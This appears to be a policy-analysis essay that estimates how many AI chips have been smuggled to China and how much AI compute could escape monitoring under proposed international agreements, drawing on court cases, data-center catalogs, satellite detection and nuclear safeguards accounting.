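The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89 percent of the alleged H100-equivalents, so the estimate from diversion depends heavily on what happened in those two cases.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case, including the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. They allege that the three sent servers through a company in Southeast Asia that couldn't have stored or used so many. According to the indictment, most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but the only specific value it gives is $510 million, for servers that arrived in April and May 2025. At the average computing capacity per dollar in this case, those servers amount to roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the figure in the table.

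Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, though it doesn't establish the full $2.5 billion. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself.

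According to the indictment, the group also fooled a Commerce Department officer who had come to check servers that were already in China. Sun allegedly helped set up dummy servers for the officer in December 2025. Workers had used hair dryers to transfer serial numbers from the real servers to the dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. An inspector who counted serial numbers would have recorded the diverted servers as present.

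The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, is weaker. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. But those chips could also be in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't check, or one of the counts could be wrong.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after the Commerce Department had asked for sales records, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies it was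 listing were or would become involved in diversion. The department can blacklist a company without proving that chips went to China, so the listing adds little to the evidence about the 50,000.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US government has announced no charges against it. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that the company's hardware left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, although his government is still investigating. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

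The census could change the estimate a lot. With midpoints for all the other inputs, the diversion total is about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips. Each missing H100-equivalent that the census found in Malaysia would lower the estimate by more than three, because the model scales up known cases to account for undetected ones. A credible census would have to check the chips themselves, given how the dummy servers worked.

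### A borrowed detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 25 percent partly on the detection rates it gives for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It considers these a closer comparison than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also notes that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier sales.

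That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for cocaine seizures, but it doesn't show that the rate is near 25 percent. Even within US tax data, the IRS's correction for what its examiners miss implies that they detect about 53 percent of individual underreporting overall and 24 percent of underreporting on income mainly from partnerships. Those figures also come from random audits, which nobody conducts on chip sales in Southeast Asia.

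| Detection rate | If every alleged chip arrived | After discounts like Epoch AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 170,000 |

The last column divides the 132,000 H100-equivalents by each detection rate. Lowering the detection rate from 80 to 10 percent multiplies the total by eight, while accepting every allegation only about doubles it. Better information about the detection rate would therefore narrow the estimate more than proof of every case on the list.

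A single detection rate also doesn't account for differences between schemes. Large ones are probably easier to detect because they need big suppliers and many helpers. If investigators had learned of half the trade that went through schemes the size of Supermicro's or Megaspeed's but only a tenth of the rest, the midpoint calculation would give about 500,000 instead of 610,000.

Chance also matters when two cases dominate the record. Suppose eight such large schemes existed, and investigators had a 25 percent chance of discovering each. They would find two on average, but none about 10 percent of the time and four or more about 11 percent of the time. An analyst who multiplied the number found by four could therefore estimate zero schemes or sixteen, even with the right detection rate. Epoch AI doesn't list this kind of chance among the uncertainties in its model.

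The detection rate for recent shipments is probably lower than for older ones. A lawyer quoted by Gerut says most export investigations take years, so many schemes from 2025 may not have become public by April 2026, when Epoch AI published its estimate.

### How the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates compare

An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (Grunewald and Fist, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. In one, smugglers buy small batches from resellers through shell companies. In the other, they set up real cloud companies that order large volumes and send some of the chips to China (CNAS's summary of the paper,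 2025).

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. The sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 individual chips. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, close to the paper's figure of about 100,000. This assumes that these sellers were typical and truthful. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and use the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

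The paper says its evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips in 2024, but its own model gives weaker support for that claim. Epoch AI reports the model's 90 percent interval as 17,000 to 772,000 chips, which implies only about a 60 percent chance that the total exceeded 100,000.

The same authors estimated in October 2023 that a concerted smuggling effort would have a 50 percent chance of getting more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median is about eleven times as high. They raised it after journalists reported much larger deals, so such an estimate can depend heavily on what reporters discover.

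Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians as follows:

| | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

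The two-year figures are slightly higher than the sums of the annual ones because medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly. Epoch AI's two-year total is 23 percent higher than the other estimate in chips and 47 percent higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models.

How fast smuggling appears to have grown also depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined computing capacity tripled. The first figure is more useful to a customs officer who wants to know how many parcels to look for, and the second is more useful for judging the effect on Chinese AI development.

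Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so their rough agreement does not confirm them. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are probably too high.

There is strong evidence that at least tens of thousands of H100-equivalents have been smuggled to China, and more likely than not the total is in the hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's 660,000 is a reasonable central estimate, but a range of roughly 150,000 to 2 million would better reflect uncertainty about the detection rate and about how much the evidence overlaps.

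### More enforcement and looser rules

Authorities have opened more cases since Epoch AI published its estimate. Taiwan has indicted nine people over Nvidia B300 chips, and US officers in California have arrested a technology executive accused of smuggling $300 million worth of servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Singapore has charged a Chinese executive whose two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia. At the usual eight chips per server, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 10,000 for Aperia if the company also supplied other suspect buyers.

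More cases will probably follow even if smuggling declines. Grunewald and Fist report that the Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau had only six control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau in fiscal year 2027. Gerut writes that this would double the workforce devoted to export controls. An analyst who still assumed a 25 percent detection rate would mistake some of the additional detections for an increase in smuggling.

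Penalties are a poor measure of chip smuggling. Gerut reports that the bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal semiconductor exports to China in the year to May 2026, but $252 million of that came from one company, Applied Materials, for shipping manufacturing equipment rather than chips.

Looser rules can also change the count. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler, and an H200 sold under licence doesn't count as smuggled. The number of smuggled chips could therefore fall while China's computing capacity grows. Smugglers might also concentrate on models that remain banned, such as the B200, and move more computing capacity in fewer chips.

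Nvidia says that it doesn't service or support diverted systems, that its checks have led to prosecutions, and that smuggling systems as complex as its servers is bound to fail. Lack of support may well make smuggled servers less useful, but it doesn't show how many there are. Nvidia's checks also don't always work. Grunewald and Fist describe a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data center to house 2,400 chips in case Nvidia inspected them, and shipped them to China weeks later.

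Some US lawmakers want advanced chips to include technology that reports their location, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let owners prove their chips are outside China. Either could allow random checks. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If that is right, a random sample of 1,000 H100-equivalents from around the world should include about 30 that were smuggled to China. Finding 30 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 450,000 to 940,000 H100-equivalents for the total smuggled, much narrower than Epoch AI's 90 percent interval.

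Smugglers would try to disable the software or keep their chips offline. Investigators would then have to find out whether the chips that didn't respond were in China, broken or switched off. If more than a few percent of the sample didn't respond, the uncertainty about those chips could be larger than the number of smuggled chips investigators were trying to estimate.

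## How much AI computing capacity could lie outside monitored facilities?

A smuggled chip isn't necessarily hidden. Smugglers can deliver chips to an ordinary commercial data center with a public address, and some Chinese universities even listed their restricted chips in public purchasing documents. A company can also buy chips legally and install them in a building that no outsider knows about.

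Estimates of smuggling, such as Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, therefore can't serve as estimates of hidden capacity. Suppose a country has 100 smuggled chips, 90 of them in known data centers, and 1,000 legal chips, 50 of them at unidentified sites. It has 60 hidden chips, only 10 of them smuggled. Adding the 100 smuggled chips to the 60 hidden ones would count those 10 twice.

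### Existing and proposed monitoring

No international authority requires operators to report their AI data centers, so strictly speaking there are no undeclared facilities internationally yet. Governments collect some information. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as energy and water use, but these don't reveal how many AI chips a site has. In October 2023, President Biden ordered owners of very large computing clusters in the United States to report their size and location, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

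The US Commerce Department also inspects some exported servers, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case show how these inspections can fail. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government still needs a "know your customer" scheme, or something like it, to learn how Chinese users get around the existing rules. Such a scheme would require companies that rent out computing capacity to identify their customers.

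More ambitious regimes have only been proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, three of which set limits on computing speed. The strictest would monitor any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s. The other two would require a licence for clusters starting at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second respectively (about 50 and 500 H100s at 8-bit precision), and would ban clusters a hundred times as large.

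Most existing chips would enter such a regime when their owners declared them, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think the tracking is feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If the tracking worked, the authority would have to search for hidden chips only among those made before the agreement. The capacity that could escape monitoring would therefore depend on how well outsiders could account for those chips.

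### Where did 20 million chips go?

A *material balance* compares what factories produced with what observers have located, and the remainder may be hidden, lost or mismeasured. Koopmanschap and Barten draw up a balance for AI chips from Epoch AI's data:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |

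Epoch AI had also located about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million, at particular sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That million is their judgment about how far the tracing could go and can't be calculated from the figures in the table.

Koopmanschap and Barten refer to chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the missing million could be only 400,000 B200s.

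Smuggled chips may make up much of the remainder. Epoch AI estimates that they provide a third of China's capacity. At 660,000 H100-equivalents, that implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, so the 1.12 million in the table probably leaves them out. A server sold to a front company in Southeast Asia would then fall under "other owners", and adding the 660,000 to the missing million would count many smuggled chips twice.

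Small errors in the production figure matter a lot here. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by dividing its quarterly revenue among chip models, then using estimated prices to work out how many of each Nvidia shipped. For a model that brought in $10 billion at an estimated $40,000 a chip, this gives 250,000 chips. If the true price was $38,000, Nvidia shipped about 263,000, or about 5 percent more.

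A 5 percent error in the production estimate of 20.2 million chips would be 1.01 million chips, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Assuming the other figures are right, no chips are missing if factories made 5 percent fewer than estimated, and about 2 million are missing if they made 5 percent more.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated both that category and its estimate of the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent of the total.

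The figure of 15.7 million traced chips is also less certain than it sounds, because nobody physically counted them. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then checks the result against their investment spending. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the largest customers bought 55 percent of them instead of 50, the traced total would rise by about 650,000.

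An owner could also hide chips that appear in the traced column. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. A company with holdings this uncertain could leave several hundred thousand H100-equivalents out of a declaration without contradicting the public estimate. Hidden capacity could therefore exceed the missing million, although Koopmanschap and Barten use that figure as a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster.

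### How nuclear inspectors treat a missing remainder

Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar remainder for each plant, called *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero even when nothing has been stolen, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks inside the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard error, σ, which they calculate from the known measurement errors. If they raise an alarm whenever the result exceeds 1.64σ, 5 percent of inspections where nothing was stolen will produce a false alarm. A thief would have to take 3.29σ for the chance of an alarm to reach 95 percent.

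Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and σ is 1 percent of that, or 80 kilograms. A theft would have to reach about 263 kilograms for inspectors to be 95 percent sure of noticing it in the yearly accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore draw up balances more than once a year and also use cameras and seals. They treat a large remainder as a reason to investigate, but they don't take a small one as proof that nothing is missing.

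If the standard error of the chip balance were 5 percent of production, an alarm under the same rule would be 95 percent likely only once losses reached 3.3 million H100-equivalents. That is about as many as the "other owners" in the table hold combined.

The chip balance also lacks a check that nuclear accounts have. A nuclear plant measures its receipts, shipments and stocks separately, so it sometimes finds more material in stock than its receipts and shipments allow, which reveals a measurement error. Epoch AI mostly divides one estimated total among the owners, so its figures add up automatically. To get a real balance, an authority would need production records from the factories and a separate count of chips at the sites.

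Even then, the timing of the two counts would matter. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming that installation takes one quarter. The rest were on their way to data centers or waiting to be installed. An inspector who counted only running chips would find 4 million missing, which is a fifth of the stock and four times the unexplained million. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also exclude unsold stock held by manufacturers.

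The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock has kept pace, it was near 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. A 5 percent error would now be 2 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as Broadcom, the supplier of Google's TPUs, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. An agreement that starts a year later would have to account for a much larger initial stock.

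### Known owners, unknown buildings

By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* catalog covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten use dates from November 2025. Coverage nearly tripled in ten months even though total capacity was growing fast, which means much of the capacity the catalog had missed could be found with further research.

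Most of the capacity missing from the catalog probably belongs to well-known companies, so secret projects are not needed to explain most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Even if every cataloged site belonged to one of these companies, their uncataloged sites would still have held at least 56 percent of world capacity.

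Customs records can also help locate chips, but only by country. Epoch AI combined them with domestic production figures to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share would be around 4 million of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents. Some chips may be counted in the wrong country because their shipments were falsely labelled.

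Catalogs cover China less well. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their count of verified Chinese systems as a minimum, because coverage is limited and little information is public. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. China would need about fifty sites of that size to house 4 million.

An authority could have a complete list of sites and still miss a prohibited project at one of them, because the list wouldn't show who uses the chips. AI companies rent much of their capacity, and according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some of the rental arrangements are secret.

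### Finding data centers from above

Epoch AI first finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. Analysts then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures. They look especially for cooling equipment, much of which stands outside the building or on its roof because AI chips produce so much heat. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. A model estimates cooling capacity from these counts, the diameter of the fans and the area the units cover. The analysts use that estimate to work out electrical power and then computing capacity.

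The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the cooling model's estimate, depending on fan speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for the site's computing equipment, based on images, the cooling model and other evidence about the company and its chips. If the cooling model were the only evidence, the true figure could be anywhere from 85 to 340 megawatts, and the site's computing capacity, estimated at 81,000 H100-equivalents, could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 160,000.

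Errors at individual sites matter less for a world total if they are unrelated. Suppose 86 sites are equally large and each site's estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within the factor of two. Overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel, and the total would be accurate to within about 8 percent. But if the model uses the wrong fan speed for every site, the total could still be wrong by a factor of two.

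The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes other visible features. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat and often pale roof. Electrical substations and rows of backup generators may stand nearby. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Analysts can see most of these features at a resolution of 50 centimeters, and images taken over months or years show construction.

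Satellite images can't show the chips themselves. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract from images. The Federation's study accepts this limit but argues that images are still useful for checking what companies announce. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the activity visible in images didn't always match official announcements. Both arguments are reasonable, because a twofold error is large for someone comparing two companies but matters much less to an inspector who wants to know whether a large data center exists.

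### How detection depends on size

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a small sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample is too small to establish the true detection rates. At the 95 percent confidence level, the program could still detect up to 53 percent of small sites. If the sample contained 20 sites above 10 megawatts, for example, the program could still miss up to 14 percent of sites that large.

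The classifier's false alarms matter too, because there are so many ordinary buildings. Suppose it scans a million buildings, of which 50 are unknown data centers, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so even if the classifier finds all 50, only about one flagged building in 200 is a data center. Analysts would need to check permits or electricity records, or visit the buildings, to identify them.

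Cooling equipment explains why 10 megawatts is a plausible limit. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and uses Pilz and Heim's estimates of the number of data centers:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
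| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10-megawatt AI data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The equipment at a data center with 100 H100-equivalents looks like the equipment at 43 percent of US commercial buildings. The strictest proposal would monitor groups of 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the smallest group satellites can reliably find.

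As chips improve, more computing power can also fit under the same detection limit in megawatts. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's documentation, computing equipment that draws 10 megawatts could include about 6,900 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to equal about 12,100 H100s. Horinger's Huawei chips are less efficient, and 10 megawatts there supports the equivalent of only about 4,800 H100s, so an operator who has to use such chips can hide less computing power under the same limit.

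Electricity records can help where utilities cooperate, since a data center draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. They may show heavy power use at a building that looks unremarkable in an image. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and Bitcoin mines also draw a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, so power use alone can't distinguish them from AI data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

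All these limits assume that nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think observers can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They base the lower figure on Clymer's work alone and note that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

A single hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents seems very unlikely, because it would be nearly as large as the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million, a figure implied by Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger has 7 percent of its computing capacity. Spreading the same capacity over many sites would make each one harder to find but would give investigators more chances. If there were 50 sites and each had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, investigators would have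 a 92 percent chance of finding at least one, though they might still miss most of the others.

### What two site lists could add

Two independent lists of data centers could be used to estimate how many sites both missed. Suppose one team finds 300 sites in satellite images and another finds 200 in electricity records, with 120 on both lists. The two-list formula gives a total of 500 sites (300 × 200 ÷ 120). The teams found 380 different sites between them, so an estimated 120 are on neither list.

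Large sites are easier for both teams to find, so it's better to estimate them separately:

| | Images | Electricity records | Both | Estimated total | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 60 | 50 | 48 | 62.5 | less than 1 |
| Small sites | 240 | 150 | 72 | 500 | 182 |

The number of missing sites rises from 120 to about 182, nearly all of them small. If a small site holds 5,000 H100-equivalents on average, the missing sites hold about 900,000. Assigning each missing site the average capacity of the known sites would give a much higher figure, because the known sites include all but perhaps one of the large ones.

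Epoch AI's catalog of data centers and its database of more than 500 chip clusters aren't independent lists, because its researchers use their earlier work on clusters to find sites for the catalog. Applying the formula to them would therefore give too low a total. Lists from two separate teams could have the same problem if both teams start from company announcements.

The catalog also still has few small sites. A later count by Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a total facility capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. An overlap between lists of huge, well-publicised campuses would provide little information about these smaller sites.

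### Bitcoin mining in China

Estimates of computing capacity can swing widely after a government bans large-scale computing, as they did when China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in 2021. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add blocks of transactions to the currency's public record. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research center, estimates each country's share of the world's mining power. It put China's share at 46 percent in April 2021, zero in July and August, about 22 percent in September, and about a fifth in January 2022.

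Nobody could have built that many mines in a month. Owners could have switched idle machines back on, but the Cambridge researchers thought a good part of the industry had probably kept operating in secret and later took less care to hide its location. If so, the estimated share rose in September partly because miners became easier to detect.

The researchers infer where the mines are from data on mining pools, which most miners join to combine their computing power and share the rewards. Some pools tell the Cambridge center where their members' internet addresses appear to be, and the researchers assume that other miners are distributed in the same way. Those pools account for less than half of the world's mining, and they may not be typical. Addresses can also point to the wrong country. The center warned that its figures for Germany and Ireland were probably too high for this reason, since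 there was little evidence of large mines in either.

The world's total mining power is much easier to measure than its location, because anyone can calculate it from how quickly miners add blocks. The total roughly halved between May and early July 2021. A complete shutdown in China would have caused about that large a fall if the country had 46 percent of the total before the crackdown. Many Chinese miners therefore probably stopped at first, and the estimate of zero for China may have been nearly right in early July but badly wrong by late August.

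An authority looking for AI data centers would lack one source of evidence that exists for cryptocurrency mines. Miners who join a pool have to stay in contact with it to get paid, so even secret mines leave some trace in the pool's records. A company can train an AI model without reporting to anyone outside.

The Chinese case also suggests that we can't assume a detection rate measured before a ban will hold after it. Epoch AI reached 44 percent coverage while companies were announcing their data centers to investors and applying for permits under their own names. After a ban, operators who wanted to break it would stop doing both, so the sites still easy to find would mostly belong to those who obeyed.

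## How much covert AI training could hidden capacity support, and how likely is it?

The amount of training that a hidden cluster can do depends on four things:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Utilization is the share of this speed that a training run gets. For a large run, 40 percent is reasonable, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, each H100 contributes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

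| H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^27 |
| 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 3.7 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

Training at 8-bit precision could nearly double these figures.

Proposed international agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Breaking the lowest limit in 90 days would take about 320 H100s, and breaking the highest would take about 320,000. A year-long run would need only a quarter as many chips. Satellite images seem to reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size can do 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 would need some other way to find violators.

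By outside estimates, training GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and training Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) took about 5 × 10^26. If these are right, 10,000 hidden H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in two months, and 100,000 could repeat Grok 4's in five months. The largest current runs are probably bigger, since Colossus 2 alone could do 3.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

### Why most clusters would train less

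These figures are upper bounds because they are based on every chip working on a single training run. Some chips will be broken or idle at any time. Developers also need chips for experiments before a big run and for running the finished model.

Suppose a project has 500,000 H100-equivalents. If 10 percent are out of service and half of the rest are used for experiments and for running earlier models, 225,000 remain for the main run. If slow connections between sites also reduce utilization from 40 to 25 percent, the run reaches about 4.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. With all 500,000 at 40 percent utilization, it would reach about 1.6 × 10^27.

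Divided ownership can reduce the computing power available to a secret project much further. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Together, these could in theory do 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, but they belong to many companies and universities, and most are probably busy with ordinary work. A government that wanted them for a secret project would have to take them from their owners, who would notice.

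Separate sites can train one model together by each training a copy on different data and periodically exchanging updates. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one exchange means sending 2 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Sites that exchanged updates after every training step would spend nearly all their time waiting. Exchanging every 12 hours would reduce the waiting to about 4 percent of their time, but the copies would drift apart between exchanges and the model would learn less from the same amount of computation.

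How well a state could hide such a network is disputed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips, "if they have the chips to begin with". A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, which seems too little for satellite images to detect reliably. A project with 500,000 H100s would need a hundred such sites and 600 megawatts in total. According to the paper, setting up hundreds of megawatts in secret would be feasible for a state, though not trivial.

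MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* expects a secret distributed training network to be found. It argues that the network would need tens of thousands of nodes, that technicians would have to visit each one, and that nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates a halt to advanced AI development.

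The number of nodes depends on who is cheating. An evader keeping every node below the strictest proposed limit, 16 H100s, would need about 33,000 nodes of 15 chips to assemble 500,000. A state that has already decided to break the agreement can use a hundred larger sites and staff them with soldiers or intelligence officers. MIRI's argument about technicians therefore applies much more strongly to a company than to a government. Its other main argument is that the parties would locate nearly all existing chips at the start, leaving few to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, so the two sources disagree less than they first appear to, and both treat the initial count of chips as the main safeguard.

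### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed public analysis of a secret AI project comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what its authors think governments should do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centers both can audit. Neither country trusts the other, so the plan has to work even if one hides as many chips as it can.

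The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes the analysis in *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the group expects investigators to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, but he first applies the figure to all chips and later only to China's.

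In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project assumes a hidden project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents and a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. The hidden project would then have 0.25 percent of the total, a sixth of the 1.5 percent that Alexander's figure leaves unlocated. In its supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group has also mentioned a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

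The table puts these figures on the same scale, using the 200 million for 2029 and assuming that China has 10 percent of the world's capacity, as it does now:

| Figure | H100-equivalents hidden | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 300,000 | 0.15% |
| Project assumed in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median before discovery | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% |
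| Supplement's 80% interval | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |

If Alexander's 1.5 percent refers to the whole world, it is at the top of the group's range and describes a bad case. The 500,000 figure is a third of the median, perhaps because it allows for discovery. The stock could also exceed 200 million by the time a deal began, which would raise every figure based on a percentage of it.

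Finding 98.5 percent of the chips would require much better accounting than anyone outside the industry can do today. A 5 percent error in a total of 200 million would be twenty times the size of the hidden project. Even with the factories' records, governments would still have to find out where each chip went after its first sale.

### Would it take more than a decade?

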